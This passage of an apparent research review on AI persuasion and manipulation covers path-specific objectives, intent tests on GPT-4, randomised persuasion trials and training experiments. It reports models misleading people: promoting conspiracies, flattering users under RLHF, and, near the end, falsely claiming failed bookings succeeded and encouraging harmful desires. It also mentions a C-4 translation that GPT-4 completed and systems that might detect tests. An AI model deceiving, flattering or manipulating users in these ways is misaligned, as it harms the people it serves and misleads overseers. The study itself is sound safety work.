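*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns this idea into a general method. It calls part of the world *delicate* if designers would struggle to write a reward for it and deliberate action could easily damage it. A person's political beliefs are an example. Designers train the system so that it gains nothing by changing those beliefs, and therefore don't have to decide which beliefs are best.

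Let a be an action the system is considering, ā a default action such as a neutral reply, and Z the delicate variables. Ordinary training scores the action by U(a, Z(a)), the reward that follows when the delicate variables respond to it. A path-specific objective scores it by

U(a, Z(ā)),

the reward that would follow if the delicate variables developed as they would have after the default action. If the pension company treats the saver's anxiety as delicate, it scores later turns as though the saver had received a neutral reply. The later gains from anxiety disappear, and the unsettling message is left with its cost of 0.1. Unlike an adviser trained on single turns, this one can still earn credit for useful long-term behaviour, such as remembering when the saver plans to retire.

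Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that earns 10 for reaching an ice cream before it melts and 1 for arriving late. A person is blocking the short route, which runs beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water and earns 10. The path-specific agent is scored as if the person stayed on the path whatever the agent does, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route for 1. If the person ends up in the river by accident, however, the agent takes the short route.

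The path-specific agent has no reason to change the person and, unlike an agent that loses points for any change, no reason to keep the person the same. It therefore would not take the sushi from the hungry customer in Krakovna and colleagues' test. A pension adviser trained this way would have no reason to frighten savers for the sake of later ratings, but it could still take advantage of savers who arrived frightened.

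The method is also difficult to apply to the pension adviser, because everything that affects the rating does so through the saver's mind. If designers treated the whole mind as delicate, they would have almost nothing left to train on. They have to separate what the adviser may change, such as the saver's knowledge of fees, from what it may not, such as the saver's anxiety or trust in the adviser. Farquhar and colleagues call this a complicated ethical decision. The decision matters more as persuasion improves, since a more capable system is more likely to find a way to raise the rating through a variable that nobody listed.

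The baseline problem also arises here, because designers must estimate how the saver's state of mind would have developed after the default reply to calculate Z(ā). Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy, assuming a rule for how people normally change, or holding the person's state fixed. All three remove the incentive, because none lets the estimate depend on what the system does, but a poor estimate makes the score less accurate. Over more than one step, designers cannot measure the effects the method needs through experiments alone, so they must rely on simulations or further assumptions.

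Removing the incentive also leaves side effects in place. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate variables to be *stable*, meaning that a system with no incentive to change them is unlikely to damage them as a side effect. They tested this in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users grew more interested in whatever they saw. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningful loss of accuracy, but it did not stop the drift, and even random recommendations caused some. An accurate recommender also shows people their favourite topics more often, which speeds up the drift, so a system could change people more as it became more accurate, even with no incentive to change them.

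Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that an incentive remains in a broader sense. Under their definition, there is an incentive whenever every optimal policy makes a person develop differently than they would if the system did nothing, even if the change is only a by-product. For example, suppose a system judged outcomes by the original ambition of Derek, the man who longs to be a poet but would hate the life. It would encourage him to write, and writing would change what he wants. The system would earn no reward from the change itself, as the path-specific method intends, but Derek would still be miserable.

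Despite these objections, inspectors could ask how much of the reward would disappear if the delicate variables followed their default course, which is a better question than whether an incentive exists. The amount would be large for an adviser whose reward depends on its users' anxiety, and zero for a correctly built path-specific objective, however persuasive the system became.

### What it takes to intend something

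Intent concerns the trained system's own reasons for acting. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) describes an agent by its beliefs, expressed as probabilities over causal models, and its utility function, which scores outcomes. The agent intends to affect an outcome through an action if some alternative action would be at least as good when the outcome is fixed at the value the original action would give it.

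In one example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. Louis would not plant the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway, but he would still plant it if it couldn't hurt Sibella, so he intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella. The test becomes harder if Louis gains from both deaths, because with either one guaranteed he would still plant the bomb for the sake of the other. The definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that, if all were guaranteed, would remove his reason to act. A further condition separates the result an agent wants from the one it gets. If a surgeon's patient dies, the surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived but did not intend the death, because survival was the better of the possible results.

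Whether an effect counts as intended also depends on which alternatives the inspector considers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine someone who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is having no job, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay. Similarly, an adviser that answers a question with a frightening story may intend both to answer and to frighten if the alternative is silence, but only to frighten if the alternative is a plain answer.

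Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, starts from criminal law instead. An algorithm directly intends a result if it meets four conditions:

1. It could have acted otherwise.
2. It can observe or infer the result.
3. By its own estimate, its action can cause the result.
4. It aims at the result, or it had an alternative that it could foresee was less likely to cause it.

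An algorithm can intend a result that is unlikely or never happens, just as an assassin who will probably miss still intends to kill. It also intends any intermediate step that its goal requires, so an automated adviser that can only sell a fund by frightening savers intends to frighten them.

Inspectors can apply the second half of the fourth condition without identifying an aim, but it is very broad. Read literally, it means an adviser intends to worry a saver when it truthfully answers a question about past crashes, because the adviser can foresee the worry and could have kept quiet. Ashton defends the condition as reflecting how courts infer purpose from conduct, but warns that a system that minimised every bad outcome might do nothing useful, like a self-driving car that never leaves the garage.

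Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refine Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's approach. The older definition could attribute to a recommender an intention to gain viewing time from a user who had fallen asleep with the app running, although the recommender could not influence that. Ward and colleagues tie intent to outcomes that the agent's decision actually causes in its own model of the world. Their condition compares the chosen policy π with an alternative π̂:

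E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y fixed as under π].

Here U is the agent's utility and Y is the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, makes the alternative at least as good. The full definition fixes these outcomes only in the circumstances where the agent meant to cause them. Suppose the adviser sends a frightening message and the saver switches funds. If a plain message would have served the adviser just as well with the switch guaranteed, the adviser intended the switch. If a plain message would also have served just as well with the saver's fear guaranteed, the adviser intended the fear as a means to the switch.

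The definitions disagree about side effects. Ward and colleagues leave out effects that the agent foresees but has no use for. Under their definition, when Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car, he doesn't intend to destroy the car. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) proposes a way to add *oblique intent*, which covers side effects that the agent considers almost certain, to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's framework. The standard legal example is someone who blows up an aircraft for the insurance and knows that the passengers will die, which English law can treat as murder. The choice matters more for a superhuman persuader, because a system that predicts people well will foresee more of its side effects as nearly certain, and a rule that covers only direct intent would excuse all the ones the system had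 no use for.

### Testing intent from behaviour

To apply Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition or Ward and colleagues' main one, an inspector needs to know the system's model of the world, its utility function and its alternatives. Ashton's version doesn't require the utility function, but it does require the system's own estimate of what its actions cause. Ashton is fairly optimistic about obtaining this, since inspectors can examine an algorithm's internal workings, which no court can do with a defendant's mind. But many systems don't record such estimates. Some learn which actions earn reward without explicitly predicting any results, and whatever model of the world a language model has is encoded in billions of numbers.

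Ward and colleagues therefore also propose a test that uses only behaviour. The tester guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system still acts as before. If it acts differently, the outcome was among its reasons for acting. They prove that this test agrees with their main definition if the system always finds the best policy after the tester guarantees an outcome, and keeps its original policy only when that policy earns strictly more than the alternative.

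Ward and colleagues tried the test on GPT-4, a 2023 language model from OpenAI. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that the model had intended to make the user seek help. In another test, they instructed the model to make a user say "banana". It kept hinting when the user said "apple" but stopped once the user said "banana".

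An inspector could test the pension adviser in the same way, by telling it that the saver has already signed the form to switch. If the adviser then stops talking about falling behind other savers, it was probably using that talk to bring about the switch. If it was only trying to inform the saver, the signed form should affect what it says less than evidence that the saver already understands the risks.

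The test can also go wrong. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied mechanically, the test implies that the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or the name may have made avoiding harm outweigh being helpful. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4.

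This problem could get worse with a more capable system. Testers can tell the adviser that a saver has switched, but they can't guarantee it, and the adviser may doubt them or recognise the test and change its behaviour. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that checking every combination of outcomes is impractical. A positive result is therefore a reason to investigate further, while a negative one gives limited reassurance about a system that could be adapting its behaviour to the test.

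### Where incentive and intent come apart

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path in the causal diagram runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. Everitt and colleagues give the same condition for an incentive, but the diagrams represent different things. The diagram for an incentive represents the training set-up and the reward, while the diagram for intent represents the world as the trained system models it and whatever goal the system has acquired. If the two diagrams match and the system acts optimally, designers who remove the path from training also remove the intent. Farquhar and colleagues describe their agents as systems that don't intend to affect the delicate variables.

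In practice the diagrams may not match. In the standard version of the video game CoinRun, an agent earns its reward by collecting a coin that is always at the far right of the level. Researchers found that agents trained on this version learned to run to the right and ignored the coin when it was somewhere else. Ward and colleagues apply their test to these results. Placing the coin directly in front of the agent did not change what it did, so the coin was not its reason for running. Training had given the agent an incentive to get the coin, but the agent had not acquired the intent to get it. When researchers varied the coin's position during training, the agent learned to pursue it.

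Intent can also arise without a matching incentive. GPT-4's training rewarded it for following instructions and being helpful and harmless, not for making people say "banana". One line in the prompt gave it that goal. A pension company could likewise buy a model whose training gave it no incentive to sell funds and then instruct it to sell them, and an inspector who examined only the training would find nothing wrong.

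An incentive is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for intent. Incentives are still useful evidence of it, since Carroll and colleagues (2023) expect them to cause a significant share of the manipulation that systems learn. But finding no incentive to manipulate in training does not rule out intent in a system that takes instructions from its customers, because a customer could instruct it to manipulate.

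### When the diagram uses the wrong concepts

Every definition here assumes that the inspector has picked the right variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show how much depends on this with a version of the trolley problem, in which someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where its collision with one man stops it before it reaches five others. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the death. If it has a single variable for both, that person intends the death, even though the events and the motive are the same.

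The agent's own concepts can differ from the inspector's in the same way. Ward and colleagues discuss a case in which Louis, driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car out of nerves and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. An observer who used one variable for the uncle and the pedestrian might conclude that the plan had worked. But Louis thought of them as two people and did not intend to hit either with the car. GPT-4 may similarly have treated the French text and the explosive as separate things.

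The mismatch could be much greater with AI systems. Carroll and colleagues (2023) point out that people struggle to clearly separate someone's beliefs from their preferences, and that an AI system may not separate them at all. Translating reliably between its concepts and human ones might require too much computation or even be impossible. Methods for reading a model's internals may reduce the mismatch. For instance, researchers have found signs that a language model trained only on transcripts of a board game represented the state of the board.

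The pension adviser might have no concept of fear. It might track only the chance that this saver will switch after this message, and choose frightening messages because they raise that chance. An inspector looking for an intent to frighten could find none, even though the adviser frightens many savers. Looking for an intent to cause the switch would be safer, since an adviser can't pursue switches without tracking them in some form. But an honest adviser may also intend a switch that suits the saver. To tell an honest adviser from a manipulative one, the inspector could change the facts of the case, such as having the saver retire next year instead of in fifteen years, and see whether the adviser still pushes the riskier fund.

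## Experiments on how far AI moves people

A causal diagram can show that a system would gain by changing people's minds, but not how far it can change them. Researchers measure that with randomised trials. They ask people what they think, randomly assign some of them to talk with an AI, and compare their later answers with those of people who did something else. The trials so far range from single conversations of a few minutes to a month of daily use. Their results depend as much on which changes the researchers chose to measure as on what the comparison group did.

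### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison with skilled humans. It reports four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell people whether the persuader was a human or an AI. They measured each persuader's effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

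The human persuaders were 132 ordinary online workers, the 87 best performers in a persuasion tournament that 1,154 workers had entered, 56 elite debaters, and 19 professional canvassers. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations over their career.

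| Persuader | Effect on agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The AI systems moved people by about 13 points. Among people who had initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the group. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each worker and debater, and none exceeded the AI average.

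Coaching did little to close the gap. The researchers invited 43 of the debaters back for eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could talk with the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and check what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. AI's lead in the same rounds of testing fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 4.6 in the table uses AI's average over three experiments.)

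Limiting the AI's length and speed worked better. The debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7 either way. The limit also cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims closely predicted the persuasive effect. This suggests that the AI's advantage comes from supplying more information, although the experiment changed length, speed and the number of claims together and can't fully separate their effects.

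The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving people a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a second decision about donating.

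In short text conversations, AI is already more persuasive than a skilled human persuader. Capping the length and speed of replies would reduce an AI pension adviser's persuasiveness to roughly human level, but it would hinder an honest explanation of fees as much as a misleading sales pitch.

The human baseline may still be useful in other settings. The experts typed to strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, or anyone speaking face to face. A doctor or friend whom the listener already trusts may also be more persuasive than a stranger who is typing.

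### Training for persuasion and the cost in accuracy

An earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), examined what makes an AI persuasive. It tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Talking with a model moved people 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. About two-fifths of the conversations' effect remained a month later.

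The researchers tried two ways of training models to persuade. Having them imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round produced no detectable gain. The second method used more than 56,000 conversations to train a reward model, a separate system that predicts how much a reply will change the listener's mind. At each turn the AI drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points for models whose code and weights are public. It raised a small one from about 6 points to about 9, level with GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model from OpenAI. Commercial models gained less, about 0.6 points on average.

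A tenfold increase in the computing power used to build a model was associated with a 1.6-point gain in persuasion, while giving the model personal information about the listener added only 0.4 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. An inspector who tests the model a pension company licensed, without the company's own training and instructions, could therefore underestimate the finished adviser's persuasiveness by several points.

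The most effective instruction was to give people facts and evidence, which moved them 27% more than simply telling the model to be persuasive. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, compared with 78% under other instructions. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points in the public models. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate.

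The falsehoods may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) helped to run the study, and AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model making more and more claims may run out of reliable facts, which would make inaccuracy a side effect of the number of claims. The inaccuracy still harms listeners, who leave with false beliefs about crime rates or hospital waiting times, whatever they decide about the policy.

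In the experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that listeners' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was linked as strongly to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones. Inspectors therefore have to check the claims, since asking users whether the adviser seemed honest would reveal very little.

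### Moving people towards and away from the truth

Most political issues have no agreed right answer, so a change of opinion could be an improvement or a loss. Changes of opinion about conspiracy theories are easier to judge. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued either for or against it. Automated fact-checking rated 91% of the theories as false.

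The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Arguing against the theory lowered average belief by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4o with its safeguards produced similar results. An inspector who recorded only the size of the change would therefore have given about the same score to a system that corrected people and one that misled them.

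Customer ratings would have been misleading here. People rated the AI that argued for the theory as more collaborative than the one that argued against it, and its arguments as stronger. Their trust in AI also rose more after talking with it. Costello and colleagues suggest that one reason is that people had chosen theories they found partly believable, so an AI that argued against the theory was also challenging their judgement.

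In another experiment, the researchers made GPT-4o less effective at promoting the theories by telling it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points when it argued against the theories, but raised belief by only 4.6 points when it argued for them. The increase was smaller partly because, in some conversations, the model started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. Even in the most accurate quarter of these conversations, however, belief in the theory rose by about 5 points, because the model could still mislead people with selected truths. Inspectors who check claims one at a time would miss this, so they also have to check whether people end up believing something false.

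Safeguards can make a larger difference than this instruction did. Costello and colleagues later tested four newer models that were allowed to invent evidence. Three raised belief by 16 to 23 points. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points.

Corrections also worked. After the first experiment, the researchers told people that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. This is encouraging for safeguards that give people a second opinion. But the correction came within minutes, so the result does not show how easily someone would give up a belief after a year of acting on it or hearing it from an assistant they liked.

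### Counting tactics instead of effects

Trials with people are expensive, so a company might prefer to count manipulative tactics in its system's replies. Akbulut and colleagues showed what such a count would miss in nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in every conversation, such as winning support for a policy. They instructed one version to use manipulative tactics and the other not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

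The researchers counted tactics in the policy conversations. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the version given only a goal, so a model may use such tactics without being told to. Yet on policy, the two versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their beliefs, agreed to sign a petition or offered money. In finance, the version told to manipulate was better at strengthening beliefs people already held, but not at reversing them or at getting people to invest their bonus. In health, it reversed beliefs more often.

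A company could therefore remove more than two-thirds of the tactics from its adviser's replies and still change customers' minds about as often. A low count is weak evidence of low influence, although the tactics may have a small effect that the trial missed. A total can also combine tactics that work in opposite directions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while vilifying other groups and making people doubt their surroundings were associated with more. A company that cut its total by removing appeals to fear might therefore not make its system any less effective. These are only correlations, however, and the model may have used appeals to fear when people were already resisting.

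Counting tactics can still help regulators enforce a standard of behaviour. If frightening a saver is wrong even when the saver ignores it, a regulator can forbid it as misconduct, just as advertising rules forbid some claims whether or not anyone believes them. Inspectors would still need a separate measure of influence.

The health experiments also show how much the control condition can affect the results. Akbulut and colleagues compared each conversation with a set of one-sided cards. The cards seemed to summarise search results in the policy experiments and analysts' views in the finance ones. In the health experiments they seemed to be reviews from a focus group, and they changed people's minds unusually often. The AI looked weak by comparison, and the version not told to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing beliefs.

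In a hypothetical example, an AI changes the minds of 40% of people in both finance and health, while the control cards change 20% in finance and 40% in health. Compared with the cards, the AI more than doubles the odds of a change in finance and has no measured effect in health, although it is equally persuasive in both. The cards may explain only part of the actual difference between the two topics, because participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, perhaps because of its safeguards. But a company that chose its own control could make its product look harmless by comparing it with a very persuasive leaflet.

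Results from one country may not apply to another either. Of 24 comparisons between India and the two Western countries, 22 showed a significant difference.

### Wanting more while liking it less

The AI in all these experiments had a position to argue for, but AI can also change people without one. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked with a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to versions of the model whose internal activity had been adjusted to make it seek a relationship more or less strongly. The warm versions joked, expressed feelings, claimed personal experiences and showed interest in the user, while the cold ones were formal and distant.

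In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging, out of 100, than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. Meanwhile, people became sadder when their conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster with the warm versions. By the end of the month, people who had talked with a warm version were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues found no benefit to their emotional or social health.

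About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that one additional person developed this pattern for every 23 who talked with a warm version instead of a cold one. Moderately warm versions created the strongest attachment, while the warmest ones put people off.

These changes are a few points in size, far from addiction. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose access, so some of it may be ordinary reluctance to say goodbye. Still, because people were randomly assigned, the warmth probably caused the difference between the versions.

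The trial matters for the effect target because an inspector's conclusion would depend on the question asked. Users of the warm versions would seem to be losing interest if the inspector asked whether they enjoyed the conversations, but would seem to approve of the product if asked whether they wanted more. A company could present the second answer as the endorsement that some regulators might accept as a baseline. A single-session test would have missed the problem, since warmth had no detectable effect a month later on interest in AI companions in a separate group who talked with the model only once.

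### Measures that disagree

Most persuasion research measures opinions, on the assumption that opinions lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 14,779 British adults and real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across fifteen combinations of model and instructions, and 0.18 across eight strategies.

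With so few cases, the researchers could have missed a moderate correlation. Other results suggest that the effects on opinions and signatures do differ. Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions, but the worst of the eight for winning signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already did. Similarly, a pension adviser might get savers who already liked the riskier fund to sign the form without changing savers' opinions of it, and an inspector who surveyed opinions would miss the effect on people's savings.

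The conspiracy experiments showed a similar gap between what people believed and what they would post. Costello and colleagues asked people to write a mock social media post about their theory and say how likely they were to share it. Arguing against the theory cut the proportion of people willing to post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Arguing for it raised that proportion by at most 9 points, even with models that increased private belief by 20 points or more. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe.

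Developers also use automated tests, in which a second AI plays the listener or judges the arguments. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published tests on the same fifteen models. Seven different models came first on at least one test. The average correlation between the rankings of the eight reliable tests was only 0.25, where 1 means perfect agreement, and it was zero among the five most advanced models. If the tests measured one ability, their rankings should have been similar.

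A persuasion score mixes ability with willingness. In one test, models had to argue for false claims, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim instead in 64% of its answers. When it did support the claim, it convinced the listener 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. The low overall score is useful to a regulator who wants to know how the model treats ordinary users, but a regulator who fears that someone will remove its safeguards needs the 91% figure.

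Automated tests also depend on how well an AI can stand in for a person. AISI researcher Gausen (2025) argues in the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* that how persuasive an argument is depends on who reads it and what they already believed. Gausen's team therefore regards randomised trials with people as the best available method. Automated tests can still help developers compare many versions of a system cheaply and decide which to test on people.

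### What trials cannot show

The trials are short compared with how long people use AI. The longest follow-up came ten months after a conversation, and the longest period of regular use was a month, so we don't know what happens to someone who consults the same assistant for five years. The effects of a single conversation fade, but this is only slightly reassuring, because an adviser that talks with a saver every week can keep influencing them even if no one conversation has a lasting effect. Repetition could strengthen the effect or weaken it, as it did with the appeal of warm companions.

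Trials also miss any influence AI has on the control group through friends and the media. The overall effect also depends on what the AI replaces. A voter who would otherwise have read a misleading leaflet may end up better informed after talking with a persuasive AI, while one who would have talked with a knowledgeable friend may end up worse informed. Researchers pay participants to keep talking, so their trials provide little evidence of how many people would do so unpaid.

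Some experiments would be wrong to run. Costello and colleagues had to correct the false beliefs they had created, so they could not learn how long those beliefs would otherwise have lasted. The donation experiment put £1 at stake, and no ethics committee would let researchers randomly assign savers to an adviser that tries to drain their pensions. Kirk and colleagues studied the general population, but they point to reports of mental health crises among vulnerable users of AI companions. A risky experiment could hurt these users most, so inspectors may have to learn about them from complaints, medical records and court cases.

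Researchers can only test models that exist. The *Science* experiments suggest that a model with a hundred times the computing power would shift opinions by about 3 points more. But Hackenburg and colleagues found a larger gap between two models of the same size, so new training methods could easily make that forecast too low. A trend from nine-minute conversations also can't predict the effect of abilities that nobody has observed, such as planning over several years how to persuade one person, or coordinating what an AI tells a whole group of friends. Some theories of communication, however, hold that there is a limit to how far anyone can be persuaded, and better models may reach it. A reassuring trial is therefore evidence about the system tested, and inspectors need to repeat it when that system changes.

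### Research that would help

The most urgent work is to set up long-term comparison groups while researchers can still find people without regular access to AI. Many people who would not give up AI entirely might agree to go without one kind of product, such as an AI companion or financial adviser. Companies could also introduce a product in stages and choose at random which towns or workplaces get it first. People who talk with one another would then mostly gain access at the same time, so users would influence fewer people in the comparison group, and researchers could detect effects that spread from person to person. The comparison would end when the final group gained access, so regulators would have to ask for delays of a year or more to learn about slow changes.

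Besides the usual ratings of agreement, trials need outcomes that outsiders can check, such as participants' answers to factual questions. Researchers could include some questions whose answers favour the AI's side and some whose answers count against it. For example, if an AI adviser recommended the riskier of two funds, and savers then knew that fund's best years but not its worst, the adviser had probably been selective with its facts.

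Researchers could learn more from follow-ups if they gave people independent information before asking again. For example, three months after the conversation, a panel with no link to the company could present balanced evidence to savers who had used the adviser and to savers who had not. If both groups then chose about the same share of the riskier fund as the adviser had recommended, it had led people to the choice they would have made with good information. If its users moved back towards the other group's original choice, its influence had depended on what they didn't know. If the groups still differed, the adviser had changed something that the evidence could not reverse, and inspectors would need to find out what. This test would approximate Tarsney's standard of informed reflection and be easier to apply, at least for questions that a panel can summarise fairly. The corrections in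 the conspiracy experiments were a first step, but they came immediately, presented only one side and were delivered by another copy of the AI.

Better experiments will be hard to compare unless researchers agree on what to report. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend using several tasks that match the risk in question, reporting refusals separately from success, stating how closely scores correlate with a model's general ability, and checking automated results against human judgements. The trials with people suggest some additions. Each trial could report opinions, behaviour and factual knowledge side by side, and use the same few control conditions, such as a neutral conversation, a balanced fact sheet and a skilled human, so that a company couldn't pick only the comparison most favourable to its product. Developers could also test a model's persuasive ability before its final safety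 training, when it is less likely to refuse, and give regulators both that result and the finished product's.

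## Experiments on whether training rewards manipulation

Researchers test whether training pushes a model to influence people by training it on a chosen reward and comparing its behaviour before and after. In the *Science* experiments, they deliberately rewarded persuasion. In other experiments, they rewarded something that sounds harmless, such as a user's approval, and models still learned to mislead people.

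### How approval can reward influence

Many developers train assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose the reply they prefer from each pair, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the assistant so that the reward model scores its replies highly. A reply can score highly because it is good or because it makes people think it is good.

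Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model more sycophantic. In their idealised version, training makes the probability of a reply y to a message x proportional to

π_base(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y)),

where π_base is the model's original probability of giving that reply, r is the reward and β is the strength of training. Sycophancy rises if e^(β·r) is larger, on average, for replies that agree with a user's mistake than for replies that correct it.

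Inspectors can compare average rewards when training is light, but under heavy training a few replies with very high scores can decide the outcome. Suppose that half of the pension adviser's replies to an overconfident saver flatter the saver and half correct them. Every correction earns a reward of 1. Nine in ten flattering replies are clumsy and earn 0, but one in ten is skilful and earns 3. Flattery earns only 0.3 on average, so the reward seems to favour honesty, even though the highest-scoring replies are flattering.

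| Strength of training (β) | Share of replies that flatter (invented example) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 1 | 52% |
| 2 | 85% |

Light training reduces flattery, but heavy training makes skilful flattery dominant. Inspectors therefore need to look at the highest-scoring replies as well as the average, especially in a persuasive model, which is likely to produce more skilful flattery.

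Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and scored the replies with the reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a model draft several replies to each question and send the highest-scoring one. Sycophancy rose with the number of drafts on questions where agreement had scored higher, and fell on the others. Before anyone uses a system, inspectors could therefore predict from its reward model whether this selection will raise or lower sycophancy.

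A developer can cancel the effect by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a falsehood. In the invented example, a penalty of 0.86 would return flattery to 50% at the heaviest level of training. But this requires a detector that reliably identifies such agreement, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

### Learning to exploit users

Companies can also train directly on their users' ratings, which cost less than paid reviewers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small public model that had already gone through safety training. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs up or down. The researchers used four settings:

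- In therapy conversations, users wanted support for harmful desires such as taking drugs. The model learned to encourage them.
- In travel bookings, the booking tool failed, but users could not see this. The model learned to claim success or to talk users out of the trip.
- Some users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, because simulated users who went ahead enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards.
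- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with even extreme views.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, and also in larger models from another developer.

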